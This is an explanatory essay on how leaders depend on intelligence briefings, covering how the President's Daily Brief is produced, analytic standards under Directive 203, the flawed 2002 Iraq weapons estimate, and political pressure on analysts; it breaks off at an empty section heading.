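# Policymakers' dependence on intelligence briefings and competitive analysis as a remedy

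## What a leader depends on when reading an intelligence briefing

An intelligence briefing is a short written or spoken report in which someone selects and interprets evidence for a person who must make a decision. Presidents, ministers and military commanders receive such reports daily but can seldom check them, because the original intercepts, satellite images and agents' reports are secret and bulky, and most take training to read. The leader may also have only half an hour for the briefing. People who supervise AI research through AI-written reports are in a similar position.

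Two American intelligence products come up throughout the literature. The President's Daily Brief (PDB) is a daily intelligence summary for the president and a few senior officials. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal assessment of one major question. It presents the intelligence agencies' agreed view, and an agency that disagrees can record a dissent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, oversees both.

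### One set of evidence, two reports

Suppose that analysts hold five pieces of evidence about an invented country, Northland. Two brigades have moved to within 30 kilometres of a neighbour's border. Northland holds an exercise in that area every autumn. Satellite images show a field hospital, which last year's exercise lacked. An untested informant reports that the army has cancelled officers' leave. Intercepts show no orders for extra ammunition. One analyst writes:

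> Northland is positioning forces for a possible attack. Two brigades have moved to within 30 kilometres of the border, a field hospital has appeared, and a source reports that officers have had their leave cancelled.

Another writes:

> Northland has begun its annual autumn exercise. Two brigades have moved to their usual training area, with more medical support than last year. There is no sign of extra ammunition.

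A president who reads the first version may telephone the neighbour's prime minister, while one who reads the second will probably turn the page. The two versions differ in framing, which is the choice of question, emphasis, wording and omissions that steers how a reader interprets the same evidence. The first analyst asked whether this could be an attack and left out the annual exercise and the ammunition, while the second asked what Northland was doing and left out the cancelled leave.

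Every report has a frame, and most frames are honest. Politicization means bending an assessment towards what a political leader wants, either under pressure or by anticipating the leader's wishes. If the second analyst chose the calm version because the president had just signed a treaty with Northland, that is politicization, but choosing it because thirty autumns in a row had been quiet is ordinary judgement. The wording could be the same in both cases, so a reader can rarely detect politicization from the report alone.

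Competitive analysis means having a second group assess the same question separately, so that the reader can compare results. A president with both Northland reports would know that the evidence can be interpreted in two ways and could ask about the field hospital, though the comparison would not show which interpretation was right.

### How a daily brief gets made

A CIA memo of January 1970 traces one hypothetical issue of the President's Daily Brief (PDB) hour by hour. The memo is attached to *Transmittal of Memorandum on President's Reading Package* (Marshall, 1970), a review that Andrew Marshall wrote for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Four writers took turns producing the PDB. The two on duty arrived by nine, read the overnight cables, intercepts and clandestine reports, and sat in on meetings of the CIA's regional analysts. By mid-morning they had a list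 of candidate items for the next day's brief, which already excluded most of the world.

Analysts' drafts came in after lunch. The PDB writers trimmed them, added a paragraph or two of interpretation to some, and rewrote others to sharpen the message, checking any change of substance with the analysts. Starting at four o'clock, three levels of reviewers, up to the CIA's director, asked for revisions. The director could also order an item added. One writer came back at one in the morning to update the text before couriers left at six. In the memo's example, the White House duty officer had by then suggested dropping an item because the president already knew the subject, and the writer dropped it.

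By 1995, according to *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), work on the President's Daily Brief began each day with briefers returning from their morning sessions and telling the staff what officials had asked and what they wanted more of. The staff considered this alongside new secret material and topics the newspapers were likely to highlight. Briefers then carried the finished document to each reader by hand and stayed to answer questions.

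A leader can depend heavily on the briefer. Beth Sanner, who briefed Donald Trump during his first term, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that she combined reports from different agencies into a single story because a book of six unrelated items is harder to absorb. She also pointed out that someone could tilt the analysis without changing the text, by telling the briefer to skip an item or by contradicting the briefer in the room.

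For the Northland report, the choices along the way would look like this:

| Step | What someone chooses | In the Northland case |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which places and people to watch | Whether anyone photographed last year's exercise for comparison |
| Analyst | The question, the sources to rely on, the likelihood and the confidence level | "Is this an attack?" or "What is this?" |
| Reviewers | Wording and strength of claim | "Possible attack" or "larger exercise than usual" |
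| PDB staff | Which items run, in what order and at what length | Whether the sentence on ammunition survives the cut |
| Briefer | What to say aloud and what to leave on the page | Whether to mention that the informant is untested |
| White House aides | What reaches the president | Whether the president hears of Northland at all |

### Where dissent enters

The President's Daily Brief (PDB) began in 1961 as a checklist for President Kennedy, whose military aide wanted one document that contained everything worth the president's attention and fit in a breast pocket. It still consists of short items, many of which present a new secret report with a few paragraphs of context, and Treverton records an unkind description of it as "CNN plus secrets".

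The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, writes estimates in response to questions. Its products range from a quick single page to a months-long study of an adversary's nuclear capabilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The agencies negotiate the text of an estimate, and an agency that cannot accept a judgement has its own view printed alongside, as happened in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Shorter council papers can also include dissents. In 2025 the council assessed that Venezuela's government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted a claim by President Trump, and the FBI disagreed with the council. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, later said he agreed with the FBI. The printed dissent gave readers who disliked the main finding a documented alternative. Such an alternative is useful when it is right, but when it is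 wrong it makes a correct finding easier to dismiss.

A dissent appears in the PDB only if the editors let it through. According to the CIA's 1970 memo, the agency did not formally coordinate the brief with other agencies, though its writers tried not to contradict the wider community's views. An agency that objected therefore had no set place to do so. Sanner, who ran the PDB for ODNI for two years, wanted its staff to ask the council's specialists whether a dissent was valid and whether the editing had kept it accurate. That is a sensible check, but people other than the dissenter still decide how much space the dissent gets.

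Agreement among agencies also has a weakness. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, recalled that for a long time the same group wrote the annual estimate on the Soviet Union and was naturally tempted to make the previous year's estimate look prescient. He thought this could mislead a reader over several years.

The CIA has also stopped co-authoring joint assessments with the council, according to two US officials cited in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Decision-makers therefore get fewer reports that combine the agencies' views, including on Iran. Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August 2026, reportedly wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordination, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which summarises a *New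 York Times* report.

### What Directive 203 requires of a writer

According to ODNI, the 2004 law that created it required it to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with later technical amendments, requires the same qualities of all analysis. It also requires analysts to follow nine standards of "tradecraft", meaning professional method.

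Under those nine standards a writer must:

- describe the quality and credibility of the sources;
- explain the uncertainty in each major judgement;
- separate information from assumptions and judgements;
- assess plausible alternatives;
- address what the matter implies for the reader;
- argue clearly, acknowledging significant contrary information;
- explain any change from earlier assessments, and bring significant differences between agencies to the reader's attention;
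- make the most accurate judgement possible, without dodging hard calls for fear of being wrong;
- use visual material where it helps.

For likelihood, writers must choose from one of two fixed sets of terms:

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
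| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, so an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. A writer must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

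Both Northland reports would fail. The first omits contrary information and does not mention that its informant is untested. The second offers no alternative explanation. A version closer to the directive might run:

> Northland has begun its annual exercise, and an attack this month is very unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. We cannot explain a new field hospital, and an untested source reports cancelled leave. We would change our view if Northland moved extra ammunition to the border.

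This is duller than either original but much more useful, because the president can see what the judgement is based on and what would overturn it.

Each agency enforces the standards by reviewing its own products. ODNI reviews products more widely and reports its findings to Congress, and an ombuds hears analysts' confidential complaints about bias or politicization. These checks do little to influence which subjects a briefing covers. The rules on timeliness and relevance come closest, but they apply to each product separately, so a briefing can still omit an important subject even if every item in it complies.

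### How much presidents use the brief

Treverton's study gives a favourable picture of intelligence briefing under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. The elder Bush, a former head of the CIA, read the President's Daily Brief first thing each day with a CIA officer and usually Scowcroft. Other officials read it largely because the president did. Clinton dropped the oral briefing for a time and read the document later in the day, often together with the State Department's *Morning Summary*, which several officials preferred because it was more provocative and had more of a point of view. In the younger Bush's second term, specialists came in person to discuss single subjects at length.

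Across all three administrations, officials valued the briefers at least as much as the document. One episode suggests why. In August 1991, a warning at the end of the PDB had its effect because President Bush had somebody to ask about it. The item, which appeared on the Saturday before the coup attempt in Moscow, gave the CIA's view that such an attempt was very likely. Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, remembered Bush asking him whether to take it seriously. Gates said yes and explained why.

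These are mostly the recollections of senior officials, who have little incentive to recall times they didn't read their briefings, and the CIA's research centre sponsored the study. Marshall's memo is a useful counterweight because he wrote it privately, at the time, for a man who wanted to know what was going wrong. He reported a "widely shared suspicion" that Nixon never read the PDB. Nixon's morning package also included a memorandum from the White House Situation Room under Kissinger's signature, which Marshall thought might be the only part the president read. Only about a third of the PDB's items also appeared in that memorandum.

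Marshall's evidence was indirect. He had surveyed Nixon's marginal notes, and only about one package in six had any. But later releases support his finding. The National Security Archive's *Nixon, Kissinger, and the President's Daily Brief* concludes from declassified memos, some with Nixon's handwritten comments, that Nixon focused on Kissinger's cover memos. Nixon ignored the CIA but was no less dependent, because he relied on Kissinger's staff, who supplied about 60% of the memorandum's items in the period Marshall sampled and mixed policy argument with the intelligence.

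Trump has preferred oral briefings to reading. Helgerson notes in *Getting to Know the President*, a history published by the CIA, that Trump said he did not often read. Sanner said that in his first term he had two or three oral briefings a week, each lasting 30 minutes to an hour. *Politico* counted 12 in-person briefings between his second inauguration and early May 2025. The White House replied that he was in regular contact with his national security team and constantly informed of classified briefings. Sanner thought one session a week was too few. She acknowledged that other presidents had skipped oral briefings, but noted that Clinton at least read the written briefing.

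Sanner offered reassurance about the first term, saying that several people in the West Wing took the brief daily and any of them would have brought the president something urgent. That safeguard weakens when fewer people receive the brief. The second Trump administration tightly restricted access to the PDB, partly because of earlier leaks, according to *Trump administration has tightly restricted access to president's daily intelligence brief*, by Lillis, Atwood and Cohen for CNN. But a short list may encourage candor. The elder Bush kept his to about six people because he believed the CIA's writers would hold back if copies circulated.

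During the Iran war of March 2026, according to The New Republic, officials told NBC News that Trump watched a daily video of about two minutes showing the largest strikes on Iranian targets in the previous 48 hours. He also heard from military and intelligence advisers, foreign leaders and the news, according to Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*, and administration spokespeople disputed the suggestion that he was missing the full picture. The Daily Beast's *Childish Way Trump’s Officials Brief Him on Iran War Is Leaked* quoted one official's defence that "we can't tell him every single thing that happens". Every briefing has to omit something, but a reel of the most successful strikes will leave out the failures, even if each clip is genuine.

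### Facts, interpretation and the agenda

Scowcroft told Treverton's readers that decision-makers accept facts, such as the number of Soviet missiles, more or less completely. He said they trust interpretation a little less, such as an explanation of what Boris Yeltsin's collapse in a meeting means, and often treat predictions as one opinion among many.

Leaders depend almost entirely on briefings for facts such as missile counts, which they can't gather themselves. They depend on briefings less for interpretation, because they can ask for reasons, consult someone else or draw on what they know. When the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would win Nicaragua's election, George H. W. Bush bet the briefer an ice cream cone that the agency was wrong, and won.

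A leader's third dependence, which Scowcroft's scale does not cover, is on other people's choice of what gets onto the agenda. Being skeptical of doubtful forecasts does not help a leader notice an item that was left out. Before the 2016 election, a career analyst, Ted Gistaro, chose the eight topics on which the agencies would brief both candidates. The candidates could ask for others, but that helps only someone who already suspects what is missing. The motives for such choices are mixed. Marshall found that the PDB's writers judged what was timely largely from the press, and included some items so that nobody could later accuse them of failing to warn. Some of Kissinger's staff told Marshall that writing for the morning package let them prepare the president for issues they meant to raise soon.

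Marshall warned Kissinger that he could be in trouble if Nixon missed something important because it was in the PDB but not in the memorandum. A rival team might have improved the analysis of any item that Nixon read, but it could not have helped with the two-thirds of the PDB that he may never have seen.

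## Finding where an assessment became one-sided: Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American and British forces invaded five months later. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Most of the agencies' claims about other weapons were also wrong, though they were right that some Iraqi missiles could fly further than the United Nations allowed.

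Much of the paperwork is now public, so we can trace the error from what the public read back to what the agencies had. The record has gaps. When the National Security Archive (2004) requested the secret estimate, the CIA supplied 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. But the government had already released the summary at the front of the estimate, called the key judgements, and official inquiries in Washington and London questioned many of the people involved.

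### Written in three weeks

The National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) began with a request from Congress. On 9 September 2002, during the debate about military action, Senator Richard Durbin wrote to the director of central intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. Durbin was worried that no such estimate existed on Iraq's weapons. Three other senators sent similar letters within eight days.

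An NIE typically takes three to six months. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the timetable for this one. Four senior officers assembled a draft from existing papers and circulated it on 23 September. Agency analysts met only on the 25th, and a second draft went out the next day. The agencies' senior representatives approved the text on 1 October. There was no time for the usual review by outside experts, and the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

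Haste did some damage to the October 2002 estimate, but most of the analysts thought that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed. It collected the analysts' complaints in a chapter called *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. A CIA analyst wished that someone had qualified the sentence about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium. A State Department analyst disagreed with the passage on drones but never joined the Air Force's dissent from it, and he blamed the pace.

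The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reached a similar view in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). It found that the agencies had made most of the basic errors, and passed them on to policymakers, well before anyone asked for an estimate.

### An assumption that nothing could disprove

A decade earlier the agencies had made the opposite mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraq went on deceiving UN inspectors for years. When the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information, and from then on they had no informant inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. Analysts reasonably expected Iraq to take advantage of the inspectors' absence, and they began to look for signs that it was doing so.

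The Senate committee described how this expectation affected each stage of the work. Intelligence collectors were instructed to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether it had any. Analysts assumed that informants who said the programmes had ended were lying or ignorant, but valued those who described active programmes. When Iraq bought industrial goods through front companies, analysts read the secrecy as a sign of weapons work, although Iraq bought innocent goods in the same way. When firm evidence failed to appear, analysts attributed this to Iraqi concealment.

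UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited the Amiriyah vaccine institute, which the estimate had identified as a site for making biological agents. They found no sign of such work. Many analysts discounted the result because they thought the inspectors were too inexperienced to see through Iraqi deception. It is hard to think of any observation that these analysts would then have counted against the theory. The agencies had procedures for this situation, such as devil's advocates and red teams, but the committee found that nobody had used them.

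The WMD Commission was more forgiving about the assumption itself. It thought an estimate based openly on Iraq's past behaviour would still have been wrong, but much easier to defend. It objected to the use of nearly worthless secret reports to make an inference look like knowledge. A president can judge the argument "Iraq has always cheated, so we think it is cheating now" as well as any analyst can, but has to take it on trust once it appears to rest on secret sources.

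### The aluminium tubes

At the end of 2000 the agencies still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear programme. Their view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. One way to enrich uranium for a bomb is to spin it as a gas in a centrifuge. A strong tube can serve as the centrifuge's spinning rotor or as the body of an artillery rocket.

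The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, supported the CIA by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Energy Department, which had the nuclear experts, judged them a poor choice for centrifuges and thought Iraq more likely wanted them for an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) and the International Atomic Energy Agency sided with the Energy Department.

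Everybody agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement about what was possible led many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to treat the tubes as evidence of what Iraq was doing. The CIA told policymakers that other agencies disagreed, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story".

The estimate said that "most agencies" believed the tubes, together with some other purchases, were "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. Those agencies were the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. The last two collect intercepts and satellite pictures and do not weigh all the evidence on a question. The Senate committee pointed out that the agencies that do had split two against two. A senior intelligence official complained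 to the WMD Commission that in an NIE the FBI has the same vote as the Energy Department, even when one of them knows the subject far better.

The Energy Department rejected the main piece of evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on the remaining evidence, including purchases of magnets, the movements of nuclear scientists and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The Niger report later turned out to come from forged documents. Only INR dissented from the conclusion. It thought that Iraq's activities did not add up to "a compelling case" for a full nuclear programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

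INR was right about the programme, and both departments were right about the tubes. The CIA had stressed the tubes' fine tolerances, which seemed excessive for a rocket. The Iraq Survey Group found several ordinary explanations. Engineers wanted their rockets to fly straighter, and they feared a chief who demanded quick results. Some had tightened the specifications just to look effective. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed that, but INR had noticed other clues. Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, and it was unusually careless about keeping the purchase secret.

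### One informant and one tanker truck

The judgement on biological weapons depended heavily on an informant code-named Curveball, who fabricated an account of mobile units for producing biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, and the Pentagon's human intelligence service translated his reports and passed them along but did little to test them. The WMD Commission found that no American intelligence officer had met him, and that several intelligence professionals had expressed serious concern about his reliability.

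Readers of the estimate had no way of knowing how much depended on Curveball. They read that "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents" (BW stands for biological warfare). Over the following months, information arrived that cast serious doubt on him, but CIA officials failed to pass it on. Meanwhile Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was trying to remove every dubious claim from the speech he would give to the United Nations in February 2003. He did what a careful reader should do, but he couldn't challenge a source whose problems nobody had mentioned to him.

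The assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons suffered from what the Senate committee called "layering", in which analysts build one assessment on another without carrying the doubts forward. Analysts regarded the presence of a specific type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and inferred from it that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied largely on those supposed movements to conclude that Iraq had resumed production and might have stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes, much of it within the past year.

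Some invented figures show how this affects the odds. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the truck meant some kind of chemical weapons activity, a 70% chance that Iraq was moving weapons if so, and a 70% chance that it had resumed making them if it was moving them. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In the vocabulary of Directive 203, each step is "likely" but the conclusion is "unlikely". Separate evidence of production could raise that figure, but the committee found very little that was direct or credible.

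### What changed from one version to the next

The estimate's key judgements left out some of the caution in the body of the text. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee's staff that the statement "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" should have included one of the caveats from the body. INR's opinion that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex on page 84. The document was almost twice as long as an average NIE, and many readers of estimates read only the key judgements.

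More caution disappeared three days later, when the director of central intelligence published a public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Work on this paper had begun in May 2002, after a White House meeting and four months before the senators asked for an estimate. Once the estimate was written, the council's staff removed the secret material from its key judgements and put the result at the front of the paper.

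| Subject | Secret key judgements | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department thinks they "probably are not part of the program" | "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
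| Drones | Air Force "does not agree" that their main purpose is chemical or biological attack | "most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |
| Use of biological agents | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Specific information "is yet to be uncovered" |

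The last row is easy to overlook. "Yet to be uncovered" implies that the information exists, whereas an agency that lacks information might later learn that there was no programme.

The people responsible gave the Senate committee innocent reasons for most of this. The national intelligence officer in charge had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because he did not know whether the paper would carry any agency's name, and the word would look strange if it did not. The council left out the names of dissenting agencies because it feared that Iraq would learn which cover stories American experts found believable. The committee was not satisfied, and noted that a 1998 white paper had used "probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests" without using "we". It concluded that the 2002 paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

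Still, the white paper probably gets too much of the blame. Restoring "we judge" to its sentence on biological weapons would not have told readers that the judgement rested mainly on one untested source, a caveat that was already missing from the secret version.

### The president's version

The public has not seen the President's Daily Briefs on Iraqi weapons, and the White House refused to show them to the Senate committee. The WMD Commission saw a limited selection. It considered the briefs and the more widely distributed *Senior Executive Intelligence Brief* even more misleading than the estimate, and "more alarmist and less nuanced." The underlying intelligence was much the same, but attention-grabbing headlines and repetition gave the impression of many reports confirming one another when there were very few sources. The commission thought the daily briefs seemed to be "selling" intelligence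 to keep the president interested.

It also found that some items used information from a known fabricator months after the agencies had issued a warning about that source. Others credited several sources for a claim that depended very heavily on one. Policymakers sometimes received a report that suggested a weapons programme but never received the later information that undermined that report.

The commission also described a feedback effect that bears on the argument about who misled whom. When an official interested in a subject asks the briefer about it, the answers come back as new items. Other readers see many items on the subject and conclude that it must be important. An administration preoccupied with Iraq could therefore have received more and more about Iraq without anyone telling analysts to write it.

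### What the inquiries were allowed to ask

Five official reports bear on the case, and they differ partly because they had different instructions.

The Senate committee's 2004 report on the agencies' work found that most of the major key judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying intelligence. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on weapons, and it rejected the suggestion that Vice President Cheney's visits to the CIA had amounted to pressure. The committee postponed its findings on what leaders had told the public until June 2008. It compared senior officials' speeches with the intelligence available at the time and concluded that several specific claims about Iraqi weapons lacked support, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

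The WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" but believed that they had honestly reported what they thought. The analysts who worked on Iraqi weapons all told the commission that political pressure had never caused them to alter a judgement. The commission added that the analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism", which is milder than pressure and much harder to trace to anybody. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report does not clear them of misusing it, although people have sometimes cited it as if it did.

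In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 examined both the intelligence on Iraq and the dossier that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002. Butler found that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, as PBS (2004) reported, and that its judgements went to the "outer limits" of the evidence but not beyond them. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, had attached warnings to some of its judgements. Butler called the dossier's failure to make those warnings clear "a serious weakness" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy). The intelligence services also had to withdraw some of the agents' reports behind the British case because they proved unreliable.

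The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and had the widest remit. It concluded that British leaders had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarming Iraq. In the dossier's foreword, Blair described Iraq as a "current and serious threat" to British interests. According to The Conversation, Chilcot found that this was Blair's belief and not the Joint Intelligence Committee's view. The committee had thought that Iraq's ambitions were limited to its own region and to trouble at home.

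### Did the intelligence mislead the leaders?

One account of the war is that leaders acted in good faith on bad intelligence. The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2005) used the WMD Commission's findings to support this view. Newspaper reporters had suggested that President Bush saw better intelligence than Congress did, and the White House replied that his daily briefs were more "problematic" than the estimate Congress received. By this reasoning, the errors misled the president most. In his *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), published by the Tony Blair Institute, Blair accepted full responsibility for the decision to go to war but also pointed to the failings of the intelligence.

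Good evidence supports part of this. The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and two American inquiries looked for pressure on the weapons analysts and found none. The timing also supports it, because the nuclear judgement began to shift in March 2001, when the tubes came to light, before the September 11 attacks and well before the public campaign for war.

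Paul Pillar disagrees with this account. As the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, he was responsible for coordinating the agencies' assessments of Iraq. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar (2006) argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and then used intelligence selectively to justify the decision. He thought that if the intelligence as a whole pointed to any policy, it was to avoid a war, or at least to prepare for a messy aftermath. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he distinguished the public misuse of intelligence from the politicization of analysts' work. The distinction is useful because an inquiry can find no politicization without having examined public misuse.

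Pillar's most striking evidence is his statement that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlighted. The origins of the documents fit that statement, since senators requested the estimate and the paper that came out of the White House meeting in May 2002 was meant for the public.

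Other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Salon (2004), Butler found that no recent intelligence would by itself have made Iraq a more immediate concern than some other countries. One of the estimate's key judgements was that Iraq was, for now, avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States. A Pentagon policy office, dissatisfied with what the CIA was writing, produced its own assessment of Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. The invasion went ahead even though inspectors had returned to Iraq and begun to contradict the estimate.

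Pillar's evidence is limited because an administration can rely on intelligence without requesting a formal estimate. When Senator Richard Lugar remarked in September 2002 that the president had no NIE on Iraq, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, replied, "I see the President every morning, six days a week." Pillar is also an interested witness. The instruction to avoid "we" in the white paper had come from the post he held, and an analyst has reason to prefer an account in which analysts' errors hardly affected the decision. The White House had at least as much reason to prefer the opposite account.

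The two sides are partly answering different questions. Leaders believed that Iraq had these weapons largely because the agencies had been telling them so for years, with too much confidence. But that belief does not explain why they invaded in March 2003 instead of giving the inspectors more time, and on that question Pillar has the stronger case. The evidence that the agencies bent their analysis to suit the policy is weaker. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared earlier assessments with the estimate and concluded that the change "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, which still seems about right.

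An honest estimate in October 2002 would have read something like "we suspect that Iraq has these weapons, but we have little recent evidence". It might not have changed the president's mind, but it could well have mattered more to Congress, which received the actual estimate only days before voting to authorise force.

### A diagnostic list

Someone who suspects that a briefing is one-sided can check separately for each of the faults in the Iraq case. These faults need different remedies. A better source, for example, doesn't help a reader whose summary leaves out the caveats.

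| Fault | Sign by which to recognise it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | Analysts explain away contrary evidence, and treat missing evidence as proof of concealment | "What would we expect to see if this were false?" |
| Weak source | There are many reports but few origins, and nobody on your own side has met the informant | "How many separate sources is this, and who has tested them?" |
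| Lost caveat | The summary is firmer than the text behind it, for example "has" in place of "we judge that it has" | "May I see the earlier version next to this one?" |
| Buried dissent | "Most agencies" appears without names, or the objection is in an annex | "Who disagrees, and do they know this subject best?" |
| Decision already taken | Officials order the public case before the assessment, and new findings leave the plan unchanged | "What finding would have stopped us?" |

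## Recognising political pressure on analysts

The American inquiries into Iraq found nobody who had made a weapons analyst change a judgement. But political pressure can influence analysts without an explicit demand. Readers of briefings need to recognise the subtler forms of pressure without mistaking every awkward question from the White House for one of them.

### How pressure reaches an analyst

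In his 2008 dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguished direct from indirect pressure. He later turned it into a book, *Fixing the Facts*.

Direct manipulation means a leader intervenes to change a particular conclusion by rewarding analysts who comply or threatening those who don't. In *What They Want to Hear*, Julia Curlee (2026) describes an example from March 2005, when she was a junior analyst in Baghdad. A general about to speak to the president sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest, which she did.

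Under indirect pressure, analysts receive no order but infer the answer the leader wants from the questions that keep coming back and from who still gets access. This is much harder to prove than direct pressure, and Curlee points out that analysts who give way can tell themselves they were merely persuaded.

Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* also counts assumptions built into an organisation as a source of pressure. People in an agency may share a belief so completely that leaders don't have to signal anything, because a contrary conclusion already seems unthinkable, or at least unpublishable. The belief that Iraq must be hiding weapons had roughly this effect. An order can also become routine. In the early 1960s, according to a memoir Rovner cites, superiors told military analysts to write "Headway Reports" on Vietnam, which covered progress and left out bad news.

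### Hard questions are not pressure

Leaders and analysts irritate each other even when everyone is behaving properly. Leaders tend to be confident and want firm predictions, while analysts hedge. Rovner calls this "normal friction". He said in an interview, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, that calling everyday contact between the two groups "politicization" isn't very useful.

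Suppose the president has just signed a treaty with Northland and reads that its army may be preparing to attack. He can legitimately ask what the field hospital is for, whether anyone has tested the informant, and why the analyst discounted the autumn exercise. He can also reject the assessment and act on his own view, as George H. W. Bush did when he bet against the CIA on Nicaragua. He puts political pressure on the analyst when he asks for a version in which the troops are on exercise, or when the analyst's job depends on the answer.

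The historian Michael Handel made a similar distinction in a passage that opens World Politics Review's *The Recent Past and Future of Intelligence Politicization*. A statesman may listen to intelligence advisers and then decide against their judgement, but using political authority to receive only agreeable information is another matter.

Repeated questions are harder to judge as a sign of pressure. A leader who asks a third time because new evidence has arrived is being diligent, but if the reason is that the first two answers were unwelcome, analysts learn what they are expected to write. It helps to check whether the leader questions welcome findings as hard as unwelcome ones.

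### Close enough to be useful

Analysts could avoid most pressure by staying away from policymakers, but then they wouldn't know what policymakers needed to know. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that being too far away was a greater danger than being too close, although people usually associate him with the case for distance. They usually associate the case for closeness with Robert Gates, a later CIA director.

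The political scientist Richard Betts also defends closeness between analysts and policymakers. He compares the intelligence agencies to a library that tracks every source, secret or not, and produces the relevant ones when a non-expert policymaker asks. That works only if analysts know what the policymaker is trying to decide. Betts also observes that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization simply because they disagree.

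Robert Jervis's work on perception helps explain why involvement in policy can harm analysis. People fit new information to what they already believe and are prone to wishful thinking about outcomes in which they have a stake. An analyst who helps with a policy acquires a stake in its success. Rovner calls the result "excessive harmony", in which analysts stop challenging the policy and leaders stop challenging the analysis. A former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned of the "magic circle" around senior policymakers, where the excitement of a crisis makes objectivity impossible.

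British analysts work closer to ministers than American analysts do to the White House. Lamanna (2011) suggests that the incentives to politicize intelligence are stronger in the United States, and that American analysts keep their distance for that reason. If so, copying the British arrangement in Washington could lead to more politicized analysis.

### When leaders bother

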